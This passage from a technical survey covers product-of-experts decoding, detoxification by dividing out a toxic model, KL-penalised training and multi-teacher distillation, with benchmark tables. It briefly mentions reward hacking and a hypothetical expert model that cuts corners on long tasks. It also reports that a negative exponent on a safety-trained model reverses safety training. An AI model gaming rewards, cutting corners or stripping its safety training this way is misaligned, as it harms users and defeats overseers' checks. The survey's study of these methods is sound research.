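The fix is to exclude tokens to which the main model gives a low probability before dividing. Li, Holtzman and colleagues keep only tokens with at least one tenth of the main model's highest probability. In the table, this sets the threshold at 6%, which removes the nonsensical token, so the division only has to suppress the unwanted one.

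The cutoff also protects obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give 99% probability to the token that completes "unicorn", so that token's score is close to zero and many bad tokens score higher. The cutoff removes all the other tokens.

The unwanted output in these experiments was dull repetition and loss of topic. The method searched for high-scoring continuations of 256 tokens, using GPT-2 XL against GPT-2 small and OPT-13B against OPT-125M. For GPT-2 XL, removing the cutoff reduced MAUVE, which compares generated text with human writing and gives 1 for a perfect match, from 0.92 to 0.01. With the cutoff, human raters preferred the method's coherence to that of ordinary sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

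The model to divide out has to make the same mistakes as the main model, but in a stronger form. The smallest model in the same family worked best. A much cruder model, based on three-word sequences, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73 because it makes different kinds of errors. For summarisation, dividing out a small summarising model gave worse results than dividing out nothing. Li, Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the small model's preferred summaries also being good.

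The cutoff limits how much the combination can improve safety. If the main model gives one token a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the combination has to choose it. The method therefore can't interrupt an insult or memorised passage if the main model gives every token in it a probability that high. The cutoff also doesn't restore the loss guarantee, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite if one of them is correct.

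### Dividing out a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had already combined division with multiplication to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 160,000 online comments that people had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million that nobody had. With g for the non-toxic model and b for the toxic one, the combination is

r(x) ∝ p(x) · (g(x) / b(x))^a

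The exponents 1, a and −a sum to one for any a, and the experiments on toxicity used a = 2. Before combining the models, Liu and colleagues kept only the main model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%.

The models generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The second column below gives the share of prompts for which Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, rated at least one continuation as toxic. Perplexity is computed with a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

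| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Extra training on the least toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Toxic model divided out, no non-toxic model | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Both models, as in the formula | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The full combination was much less toxic than GPT-2 or the non-toxic model alone. This is possible because the ratio g/b exaggerates the difference between clean and toxic comments.

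The fourth row uses the main model in place of g, which gives the two-model formula with v = 2. This formula still reduces toxicity, but the text is less fluent and less varied. Dividing by a model of toxic comments probably also penalises anything typical of online comments, including their harmless style. When the two fine-tuned models share that style, most of it cancels in the ratio.

Division alone also doesn't determine what replaces the suppressed text. When Liu and colleagues tried to continue negative prompts with positive text, dividing out a negative model succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 36% when they also multiplied in a positive one.

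The method worked on GPT-3 Ada, which was available only through an online service that returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. Reweighting these probabilities reduced the toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%. Models trained on about 650 toxic comments were enough to reduce GPT-2's toxicity to roughly the level the best earlier method achieved.

Later work applied the same formula to different models. In proxy-tuning, from 2024, g is a small model after fine-tuning and b is the same model before it, so the ratio transfers the effect of fine-tuning to a larger model. Model arithmetic, from about the same time, lets developers add and subtract any number of models and classifiers.

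Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, use the same kind of product to rewrite text that is already toxic:

1. For each word in a sentence, compare what the toxic and non-toxic models would put in its place.
2. Mask the words where the two models disagree most, measured by KL divergence averaged over both directions.
3. Write the sentence again with the product of the three models. The main model sees the original sentence, and the other two see the masked one.

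The rewriting method was tested on three collections of offensive sentences. It lowered the average Perspective toxicity score from 0.27 to 0.14 on quotations from a blog about everyday slights, and from 0.58 to 0.28 on a set of hate speech. Human raters chose its rewrites as less toxic about twice as often as they chose those of two earlier methods.

### When a classifier decides what counts as toxic

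The text and cause of a planted insult are known, so a fall in matches means that the product suppressed that insult. A toxicity score, however, can fall because of the classifier's biases, even if the text is no less toxic. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. A combination could therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding any mention of minorities.

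One rewrite by Hallinan and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. The original sentence is a complaint that there are "so many black people around", and the rewrite drops the word "black". This removes the racism, but a classifier that reacts to the word would also give a harmless sentence a lower toxicity score after the same deletion. The toxic and non-toxic models in both studies also learned from comments published by Jigsaw, the company that runs Perspective, so they may share some of Perspective's biases.

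Human ratings partly address this problem. For DExperts, raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. They judged the combination less toxic 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic, and found the two equally fluent. The difference is much larger in the table, but the table counts the worst of 25 continuations, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless whichever model writes them.

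None of these experiments tests a frontier model or a long agent task, in which a model takes many steps with tools. The largest model of known size has 15.5 billion parameters, and the longest outputs are mathematics solutions of at most 1,024 tokens. The toxicity experiments with DExperts stopped at 20 tokens.

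## Experiments on task performance

Developers combine models not only to restrain one of them but also to solve more problems. Researchers test combinations built for this second purpose on tasks with checkable answers. A combination should outperform the better of its two members, since a developer could use that member alone.

### One model with two prompts

Chan and colleagues gave one model two prompts for the same task and combined the resulting predictions with equal weights. For school mathematics, one prompt contained worked examples and the other listed steps to follow. They approximated both the text-level product and the linear mixture using sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles. They used 100 questions per task and five random seeds, and scored each combination by the probability it gave to correct answers.

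Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent of the better prompt alone, the product and the linear mixture, in that order.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 / 41.2 / 37.5 | 13.6 / 15.8 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 28.5 / 27.3 |
| Database queries | 36.9 / 41.9 / 39.3 | 54.5 / 56.2 / 52.4 | 36.4 / 35.7 / 33.6 |
| JSON objects | 86.1 / 88.9 / 86.9 | 95.9 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 87.1 / 86.1 |
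| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 / 78.1 / 73.4 | 84.8 / 77.2 / 75.0 | 15.4 / 33.1 / 3.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 58.3 / 54.5 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 72.8 / 71.9 | 77.2 / 75.3 / 74.2 |

The product beat the better prompt in 8 of the 15 cases. Seven of these gains were between 1.7 and 5.0 points, and the eighth was 17.7. Most of the losses were small, but the product lost 7.6 points on school mathematics with Qwen and 3.8 on exam questions with Llama. Chan and colleagues call the improvements consistent except on the exam questions, but this overstates the result, since the product won only 8 of the remaining 12 cases. The product's lead over the linear mixture is much clearer, with 14 wins and a tie.

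The mixture also gives a rough idea of the experimental error. An exact mixture of whole answers has the average accuracy of its two members. For Llama on database queries, that average is 36.9%, and the mixture scored 39.3%. For Phi-4 on school mathematics, the average is 10.4%, and the mixture scored 3.9%. Errors of this size are as large as several of the product's gains.

The 17.7-point gain is also hard to interpret. Phi-4 is the largest of the three models, yet it solved only 15% of the school problems with its better prompt, while the other two solved over 70%. Phi-4 probably often failed to finish or to state its answer in the expected form, so the product may have improved the format of the answers more than the arithmetic.

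Chan and colleagues also found that, on individual questions, the product helped mainly where both prompts were right some of the time. It helped much less where one prompt nearly always succeeded and the other nearly always failed. Qwen had more questions of the second kind, which may explain its smaller gains.

The number of possible wrong answers probably matters too. If a question has only one wrong answer, the product's odds of the right answer lie between the two members' odds, so the product can't beat the better member. It can beat the better member only when the members make different errors. The product never beat the better prompt on exam questions, which have only a few wrong options, whereas a database query can go wrong in many ways.

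Approximating the text-level product more closely also improved accuracy. With Phi-4 on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt, and the ten-particle version scored 28.5%. The product's accuracy generally rose over the first few particles and stayed flat beyond ten. The mixture's accuracy stayed near the average of the two prompts regardless of the number of particles.

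The minimum rule did slightly better than the product in 11 of the 15 cases, although it lacks the product's loss guarantee. Chan and colleagues used the minimum rule to test larger groups of prompts. Going from one prompt to two usually helped. Adding more helped Llama and Phi-4 further but lowered Qwen's scores on word sorting and database queries.

### Several views of one puzzle

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) also used a single model but varied the problem instead of the instructions. The problems came from ARC, a test made of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Rotating every grid or swapping two colours throughout changes the text the model reads but not the puzzle.

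The model first proposed several answers. Franzen and colleagues then computed the probability of each answer under several views of the task, multiplied these probabilities and submitted the highest-scoring answers. This is a text-level product restricted to a short list of candidates, so it doesn't require a sum over all texts. A wrong answer that looks plausible in one orientation tends to score low overall if it looks implausible in another.

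The system solved 71.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in 2025. That was a strong result for an open model, but leading commercial models have since passed 90% on this version of the test. The score also depended on training the model specifically for ARC and on the search for candidate answers, so the product accounts for only part of it.

### Two different models

Chijiwa and colleagues combined pairs of models from different developers after converting both models to their shared vocabulary. The smaller pair was Qwen2.5 0.5B and OLMo 2 1B, and the larger pair was Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon3 7B. The researchers used the token-level product with both exponents set to one and always took the most probable token. The exponents sum to two rather than one, which sharpens the distribution but doesn't change which token is most probable.

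The cells again give the better member, the product and the linear mixture, which in this study also works token by token.

| Task | Small pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.3 / 39.3 / 38.1 | 76.7 / 81.1 / 81.9 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 13.1 / 9.7 / 10.1 | 27.9 / 30.3 / 31.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 27.7 / 26.1 / 26.6 | 36.7 / 34.7 / 36.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 15.2 / 16.2 / 15.4 | 42.7 / 42.0 / 42.6 |

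The product beat the better member in four of the eight cases, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. The linear mixture beat the product in six of the eight. When the same models predicted bytes instead of shared tokens, the product beat the mixture in five of eight cases, so neither rule has a clear advantage.

This contrasts with the product's 14 wins in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, probably largely because the studies combined models and chose outputs differently. A mixture of whole answers can't be more accurate than the better member, but mixing the models' probabilities at every token and choosing the most probable token works more like a vote at each step. This can correct one model's error in the middle of a calculation, and it beat both members of the larger pair by five points on school mathematics.

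Taking the most probable token also raises the score of a single model. Falcon3 7B solved 76.7% of the school problems this way, but only 47.5% when Chijiwa and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 1. Chan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 or 1, so a single model that always took the most probable token might also have avoided some of the errors that their product removed.

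Part of the gain for the larger pair came from the change of vocabulary. After Chijiwa and colleagues restricted Falcon3 to tokens of at most eight bytes, it solved 79.2% of the school problems by itself. The product's gain over that figure is about 2 points rather than 4.5.

In three of four more pairs tested on the same problems, the product beat the better member, by 3.3, 1.8 and 4.9 points. The product of the fourth pair, OLMo 2 13B and Falcon3 7B, scored 69.4%, below both OLMo's 71.9% and Falcon's 76.7%. These two models had similar scores, so comparable strength doesn't guarantee that a product will help.

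Results were steadier for translation between English and French or German, where the product matched or beat the better member in all four directions. From English to German, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 17.4 to 20.5. In the other three directions, any gain was below half a point.

Chan and colleagues also combined models from different families, byte by byte, and report gains similar to those from combining prompts. Their baselines were UniTE and GaC, two earlier methods that average token probabilities. Both scored below the average score of their member models. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the members differed widely in accuracy, a setting where these methods are known to perform poorly.

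### A zero that comes from the vocabulary

Converting the models to a shared vocabulary matters far more for the product than for the mixture. Chijiwa and colleagues tested a crude alternative that pools the two vocabularies and gives a token zero probability under any model that lacks it. With this method, the mixture of the larger pair still solved 80.7% of the school mathematics problems, but the product solved only 27.6%. On MMLU-Pro, the mixture scored 42.7% and the product 1.9%. With the small pair, the product solved only 2.6% of the school mathematics problems.

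For example, suppose models A and B are both likely to write the name "Sofia" next. Model A has a single token for it, while model B has to start with the token "So".

| Next token | Model A | Model B | Product, equal weights | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sofia" | 95% | 0 (not in its vocabulary) | 0 | 47.5% |
| "So" | 0.1% | 90% | 30% | 45.1% |
| "The" | 4.9% | 10% | 70% | 7.5% |

The product's most likely token is "The", although neither model gave it more than 10%. Model B's zero rules out "Sofia", and model A's 0.1% nearly rules out "So", because A almost never splits the name. These low probabilities reflect how each model splits the name into tokens, not whether the name is correct. The mixture gives each token at least half of its probability under either model, so neither way of starting the name is ruled out.

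A proper conversion adds A's probability for "Sofia" to its probability for "So", which becomes 95.1%. The product then gives "So" 93%.

A second crude method deletes every token that the two vocabularies don't share and rescales the rest. In the example, A then gives "So" 2% and "The" 98%. The product still picks "The", and the mixture now does too, by 54% to 46%. The measured scores follow the same pattern. With this method, the larger pair's mixture fell to 75.5% on school mathematics and its product fell to 24.9%.

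Bad vocabulary matching also hurts the mixture. On the planning questions, it scored about 25% with either crude method and 36.7% with a proper conversion. A developer who finds that a product has lost most of its ability should check the vocabularies before concluding that the second model is too weak.

### Long answers

A mismatch lowers accuracy more when answers are longer. Yun and colleagues tested UniTE, which averages the models' probabilities at every token, with InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the models answered exam questions directly, UniTE scored 69.4% and the better member scored 68.9%. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, UniTE scored 73.4% and the better member scored 76.9%.

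The paper's method, SAFE, averages only at selected positions. The table gives the mean score over five benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and knowledge. The models write out their reasoning on all five.

| Models | Best member | Averaging at every token | With SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
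| InternLM3 8B, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| All three | 82.9 | 81.2 | 84.6 |

SAFE outperforms averaging at every token mostly by avoiding the damage such averaging can do. It beats the best member by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Still, combining the models at a few tokens can be enough. SAFE did so at about 5% of tokens on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15% on the others, probably because equations leave less freedom in what to write next.

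The largest gain came from combining Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which split almost all common words identically. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the models scored 49.8% and 47.6% alone. Combining them with GaC, which averages only where the main model is unsure, gave 52.4%, and adding SAFE raised this to 59.4%.

The results above are all for averages. With InternLM3 and Qwen2.5, SAFE's option of switching to the geometric mean raised the mean score on three benchmarks from 81.9 to 82.7. Yun and colleagues' other remedy for flat distributions, which adds the probabilities of longer tokens to that of their shared beginning, reached 82.4. On MATH500, the geometric mean option solved five more problems.

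### Strong and weak members

Most of these experiments pair members of similar strength, but a capable main model and a weaker corrective model differ in ability by design. The next table lists every case in the two tables of products above and in the translation tests where one member led the other by at least seven points.

| Members | Task | Better member | Weaker member | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
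| Qwen2.5 7B, two prompts | School mathematics | 84.8 | 66.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two prompts | Exam questions | 58.3 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Phi-4 14B, two prompts | School mathematics | 15.4 | 5.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two prompts | Sorting words | 13.6 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, OLMo 2 1B | Harder mathematics | 13.1 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Falcon3 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | English to French (BLEU) | 33.5 | 25.1 | 33.8 |

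The product beat the better member in three of the six cases. In the two cases where the better member was right more than half the time, the product scored 3.8 and 7.6 points below it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the formula, because a member that is usually right has few errors for the other to correct and more right answers that the other could change.

All six products use equal weights, which is a poor choice when one member is known to be better. A smaller weight on the weaker member would probably have hurt performance less, as it did on logic questions in the experiments with planted insults. A weight that changes from token to token, as in anchored decoding, might also have helped.

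### Giving less weight to disagreement

Another way to protect ability is to reduce the second model's influence where it disagrees. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, found that tokens matched wrongly between two vocabularies tend to show large differences in probability. Their method, CoRE, is a modified linear mixture with one main model and one or more assistants:

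1. Average the probabilities of all the models for each token.
2. For each token, measure how far an assistant's probability lies from this average. Call the distance δ.
3. Multiply the assistant's probability by exp(−δ/σ), where σ sets how strict the filter is. The main model's own probabilities stay as they are.
4. Weight each model by its total agreement with the average, divided by the entropy of its predictions, so that confident models count for more.

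Zeng and colleagues added CoRE to four existing averaging methods and tested it on six benchmarks, including school mathematics, trivia and summaries of dialogues. For each benchmark, they combined the two or three models that had scored best individually. CoRE raised the mean score by 1.3 points with two models and by 2.8 with three.

CoRE repairs harmful combinations of models but hardly improves on picking the best single model for each task. Its largest improvement was on trivia questions, where the best single model scored 72.1%. Combining three models with the crudest way of matching tokens lowered the score to 59.6%, and CoRE brought it back up to 72.9%. Picking the best single model for each of the six benchmarks would give a mean score of 65.3. With CoRE, the combinations of three models had means between 65.5 and 65.8, and the combinations of two had means between 64.6 and 65.7.

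CoRE's filter works in the wrong direction when the assistant model is meant to correct the main model. Suppose only two replies are possible, an insult and a polite answer. The main model gives the insult a probability of 99%, and the assistant gives the polite answer 99%. A plain average gives each reply 50%. CoRE reduces the assistant's contribution because it is far from the average, but doesn't reduce the main model's, which is equally far from it. With σ = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the insult's probability rises to 72%.

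The benchmarks used to evaluate CoRE test only ability, as do those in the other studies of task performance described here. None of them measure copied text, insults or unsafe answers, so a gain in accuracy on them is not evidence that the combination also removed an unwanted tendency.

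## Training methods whose result is a weighted product

A developer can also get a weighted product by training a single model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and distillation from several teacher models are two common training objectives whose exact optimum is a weighted product. The trained model then keeps and suppresses the same things as the product, to the extent that training reaches the optimum.

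### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers usually start from a reference model p that already follows instructions, and train it to earn a higher reward R(y) for each whole response y. A penalty on KL divergence keeps it near p. The model s they are looking for maximises

(average of R under s) − β · KL(s||p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a candidate solution

q(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / C

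where C makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β · (log q(y) − log p(y) + log C). After substituting this into the objective, the log p terms cancel and what remains is

β · log C − β · KL(s||q)

Only the second term depends on s, and it is zero when s equals q. So the only optimum is q, the product of p and an exponentiated reward that Wang and colleagues build at run time.

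The odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards, so responses with equal rewards keep their old odds. Suppose the three tokens of the earlier example are complete responses with probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) under p, and the third has a reward one point lower than the other two. At β = 0.25, the optimal probabilities are about (0.665, 0.333, 0.002). The third response falls from 10% to 0.2%, and the odds between the other two stay at 2 to 1.

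If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model p. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that p shows once in a million responses can appear in at most 2.2% of responses after training. This bound limits the max-divergence, so it applies to any behaviour, but it is of little use when the reward has no fixed range.

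A trained model only approaches this optimum, because training adjusts the model using responses it has sampled. If p writes a dangerous response once in a million times and training samples 100,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that the reward never penalises that response directly. The trained model may therefore fail to suppress the response, even though the optimum in the formula would.

### Changing the penalty after training

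Finding a good β normally takes several training runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that in principle one run is enough. The ratio q/p is proportional to exp(R/β), so

p(y)^(1−w) · q(y)^w ∝ p(y) · exp(w · R(y)/β)

and the right-hand side is the optimum for a penalty of β/w. Multiplying the reference and trained models with a weight of 0.5 on the trained one is therefore the same as training with twice the penalty. In the example, both give the unwanted response 1.5%. A weight above one corresponds to a weaker penalty than the one used in training, and it puts a negative exponent on p.

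The equality holds for whole responses. Their method, DeRa, combines the two models' logits at every token, which is only an approximation. After a given opening, let E be the average over the ways p would finish the response. The stronger penalty gives the next token x a probability proportional to

p(x) · E[exp(w · R/β)]

whereas the token-level product uses

p(x) · (E[exp(R/β)])^w

For weights between 0 and 1, the second average is never smaller than the first, and the gap is widest where the reward varies most among the possible endings. The token-level product therefore favors tokens with uncertain rewards more than a model trained with a larger penalty does. Suppose p starts with "A" or "B" equally often. After "A", the reward is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and after "B" it is always 0.5. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the token-level product starts with "A" 55% of the time, compared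 with 17% for a model trained with twice the penalty. The two give the same probabilities if the next token already determines the reward.

Liu, Guo and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models. One test rewarded a small summarising model only for the length of its summaries. The two approaches earned similar rewards at every weight, and in both cases the summaries got worse as the length reward rose. Another test used summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward learned from human preferences and weights from 0.5 to 10. A larger model judged the outputs on 1,000 posts, and the win rates of DeRa and the retrained models largely agreed, even at weights above one. The researchers also measured whether each model gave the summary that people preferred a higher average log-probability per token, and on this measure the gap between DeRa and the retrained models grew as the weight rose above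 one.

The DeRa result most relevant to preserving ability concerns Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained on human preferences with β = 0.1. That training raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 43.6 to 57.5, but cut its school mathematics score from 36.5% to 12.7%. DeRa's chat ratings were close to their peak at w = 0.5, so the researchers retrained the model with β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 54.7 on TruthfulQA and 30.0% on mathematics, which kept 80% of the gain and undid 73% of the loss. The researchers used DeRa only to choose the new β.

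*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to match the token-level product of the reference and trained models, so that only one model has to run.

### Several rewards at once

Suppose a developer trains several models from the same p with the same β, each on its own reward R_i. If the weights w_i sum to one, the product of the trained models is proportional to

p(y) · exp(Σ w_i · R_i(y)/β)

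This weighted product is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards, so a developer can change the balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this rule and extend it to penalties other than KL divergence. They apply it token by token, choosing the most probable token each time, which they acknowledge can do worse than working with whole responses.

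They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the product scored 12.8% higher in total reward than a single model made by averaging the three models' parameters. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humour better, but it requires a full training run for every choice of weights. All these scores came from reward models, so reward hacking could account for part of any difference.

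Another experiment multiplied three models that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They differ in size, and one of them learned from examples rather than rewards. The table lists the weights in the order code, safety, feedback.

| Model or weights | Code | Toxic output | School mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, 7B | 41.7 | 5.0 | 33.0 | 49.1 |
| Safety model, 13B | 26.2 | 0 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
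| General feedback model, 13B | 27.4 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 0.01 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 0.63 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 0.58 | 44.0 | 53.0 |

With equal weights, the combination produced almost no toxic output, although one member produced it 5% of the time, and it scored higher on reasoning than any member. But its code score fell below even the weakest member's, a loss to expect when only one member is strong at a task. Raising the code model's weight to 0.75 restored the code score and kept toxicity at 0.6%. Shi and colleagues report that this setting improved results on the other three tests by 8% to 33%, but that is relative to the code model, and the feedback model alone did better on mathematics.

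The exponents can also be negative. Shi and colleagues trained one model on preferences for better answers and another on preferences for safer answers, then combined them with exponents of 5 for the first and −4 for the second. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while helpfulness barely changed. Anyone who can run both models can therefore reverse safety training just by choosing a negative exponent.

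In practice, training leaves each member short of its optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that if each member's log-probability for every response is within L of its optimum's, the product falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2 · e^C · L, where C is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each member and to its optimum. They expect C to be small, but if C is 5 nats over a whole response, the bound is about 300 · L.

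### Distillation from several teachers

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies its own next-token distribution at each point the student reaches. With teachers t_i and weights w_i that sum to one, a natural objective is to minimise

Σ w_i · KL(s||t_i)

By the KL identity, this equals KL(s||r) − log Z, where r is the weighted product of the teachers. If the student can represent r exactly, training ends with s = r.

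Reversing the divergences changes the answer. Let m be the linear mixture of the teachers. Then

Σ w_i · KL(t_i||s) = KL(m||s) + Σ w_i · KL(t_i||m)

and the last term doesn't involve the student, so the optimum is m. If the reference model p and the trained model q from the reward example were the teachers, with equal weights, the first objective would leave the student with 1.5% on the unwanted response and the second with 5.1%. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) points out that the loss against the mixture is never larger than the sum of the separate losses, and concludes that training on the mixture is easier. But the two losses differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical.

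How developers compute the gradient determines whether the student approaches a token-level or a text-level product. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) applies the chain rule to responses that the student generates. By that rule, fully minimising the sum of the token divergences over several teachers would give the text-level product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead treats the sampled responses as fixed when differentiating, so training improves each prediction without accounting for its effect on later text. With several teachers at each token, this would give the token-level product.

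Some methods explicitly use a product as the training target. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains a student towards the product of its own distribution and that of a teacher with access to extra information, to suppress tokens that are likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student. It also argues for the product on the grounds that a linear mixture of two distributions with different peaks is too spread out. However, the product can be more spread out than the mixture. In the earlier example of two models that each put 98% on a different token, the product has an entropy of 1.04 nats and the mixture 0.78.

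### One teacher per prompt

Several model developers adopted on-policy distillation from multiple teachers in 2026. They first train specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, then distil them into one model. Most of them do not multiply the teachers:

| Report | Teachers | How the student learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) | One specialist per domain | One teacher, chosen by the prompt's domain |
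| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) | Twelve | Exactly one teacher per prompt |
| *Motif 3* (2026) | Seven | One teacher per example, using only the sampled token's log-probability |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | An agentic expert and an alignment expert | One teacher per response, chosen by type of task |

With one teacher per prompt, the student's optimum on each prompt is to match that teacher, including any flaws the other teachers don't share. If Beam's agentic expert cuts corners on long tasks, the student is trained to cut corners on them too, however careful the alignment expert is. Training on the alignment expert's prompts may still change the student's behavior on agentic tasks, because the student uses the same parameters for both, but the objective doesn't require it.

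If prompts of the same kind were instead sent to either expert at random, with fixed probabilities, the average loss would be the weighted sum above, and its optimum would be the weighted product of the experts.

The stated objective in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the closest to a product. It is the weighted sum of KL(student||expert) over more than ten experts, with weights that reflect each expert's importance. But the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert for mathematics, and DeepSeek sorts training samples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time. Both details suggest that each sample has only one teacher. DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the performance loss often seen when developers merge parameters, but its description gives no comparison that isolates the effect.

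Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison on a small scale in *Distill What You Trust*. They started with three specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions, each trained by reinforcement learning from the same 3-billion-parameter model. They then distilled the specialists into the original model in several ways, using the same 7,458 prompts and five random seeds.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Mean |
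|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 17.0 | 16.0 | 41.7 | 24.9 |
| Specialist for each area | 22.5 | 21.3 | 47.7 | 30.5 |
| Equal weights on all three at every token | 20.1 | 18.7 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| One specialist per prompt | 22.6 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 30.2 |
| Weights that vary by token | 21.9 | 20.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 19.3 | 16.8 | 43.9 | 26.7 |

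Only the method in the third row has an equal-weight product as its optimum. Its student kept 50% to 57% of each specialist's gain, compared with at least 84% when each prompt had one specialist. The theory predicts this kind of dilution. If each specialist were the exact optimum for its own reward, their equal-weight product would be the optimum for the average of the three rewards, so each reward would have a weight of one third. The experiment did not include the exact product of the specialists' predictions, so it doesn't show how close the student came to it.

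In the fifth row, a specialist gets more weight wherever its predictions differ more than usual from those of the starting model. This recovered nearly all the gains without labels for the prompts. It works because, on average, each specialist's predictions changed most in its own area, but both good and bad changes increase the weight. A specialist that had learned to insult users would probably get a large weight at exactly the tokens where it was about to insult them.

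Training can fail even when each prompt has only one teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* notes that a student may be able to match each teacher separately but not all of them at once. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a teacher's supervision is also harder to use where the student and teacher favour different next tokens.

### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

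Running one model with averaged parameters takes far less compute than running every member, so it matters whether the averaged model behaves like the product. The two are identical when the models differ only in a final linear layer because, as Shi and colleagues observe, averaging the parameters then averages the logits.

For small changes throughout a network, this remains roughly true. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, consider specialists trained from one base model. Call the change in parameters from the base to specialist i τ_i, and add each change to the base with a coefficient a_i. If the changes are small enough that the logits respond in proportion to them, the merged model is approximately

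base^(1 − Σ a_i) · Π specialist_i^(a_i)

rescaled to sum to one. They check the approximation by regressing the merged model's log-ratios to the base on the weighted sum of the specialists' log-ratios. A poor fit means that the changes are too large for the formula.

The coefficients don't have to sum to one, which may explain an apparent conflict between two results. The plain average in the last table gives each specialist a coefficient of one third, and it did worse than any form of distillation that drew on all three. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues used specialists from the same source but chose the coefficients to minimise the largest mismatch with any specialist in its own area. Their merged model scored 32.5 on average, compared with 30.9 for a student after 600 steps of distillation. If each specialist barely changes the model outside its own area, the best coefficients are each close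 to one, which keeps each specialist's changes at nearly full strength. The base then has an exponent of about −2 in the product. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, but *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also cites a finding that merging parameters recovers most of the gains from distillation.

Other tests favour combining predictions. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, averaging parameters earned less reward than combining predictions. Zephyr's chat ratings fell when Liu, Guo and colleagues averaged parameters instead of combining logits. With the weights of 5 and −4, the model with combined parameters only repeated a single word. Such weights move the parameters far beyond both models, where the small-change argument no longer applies.

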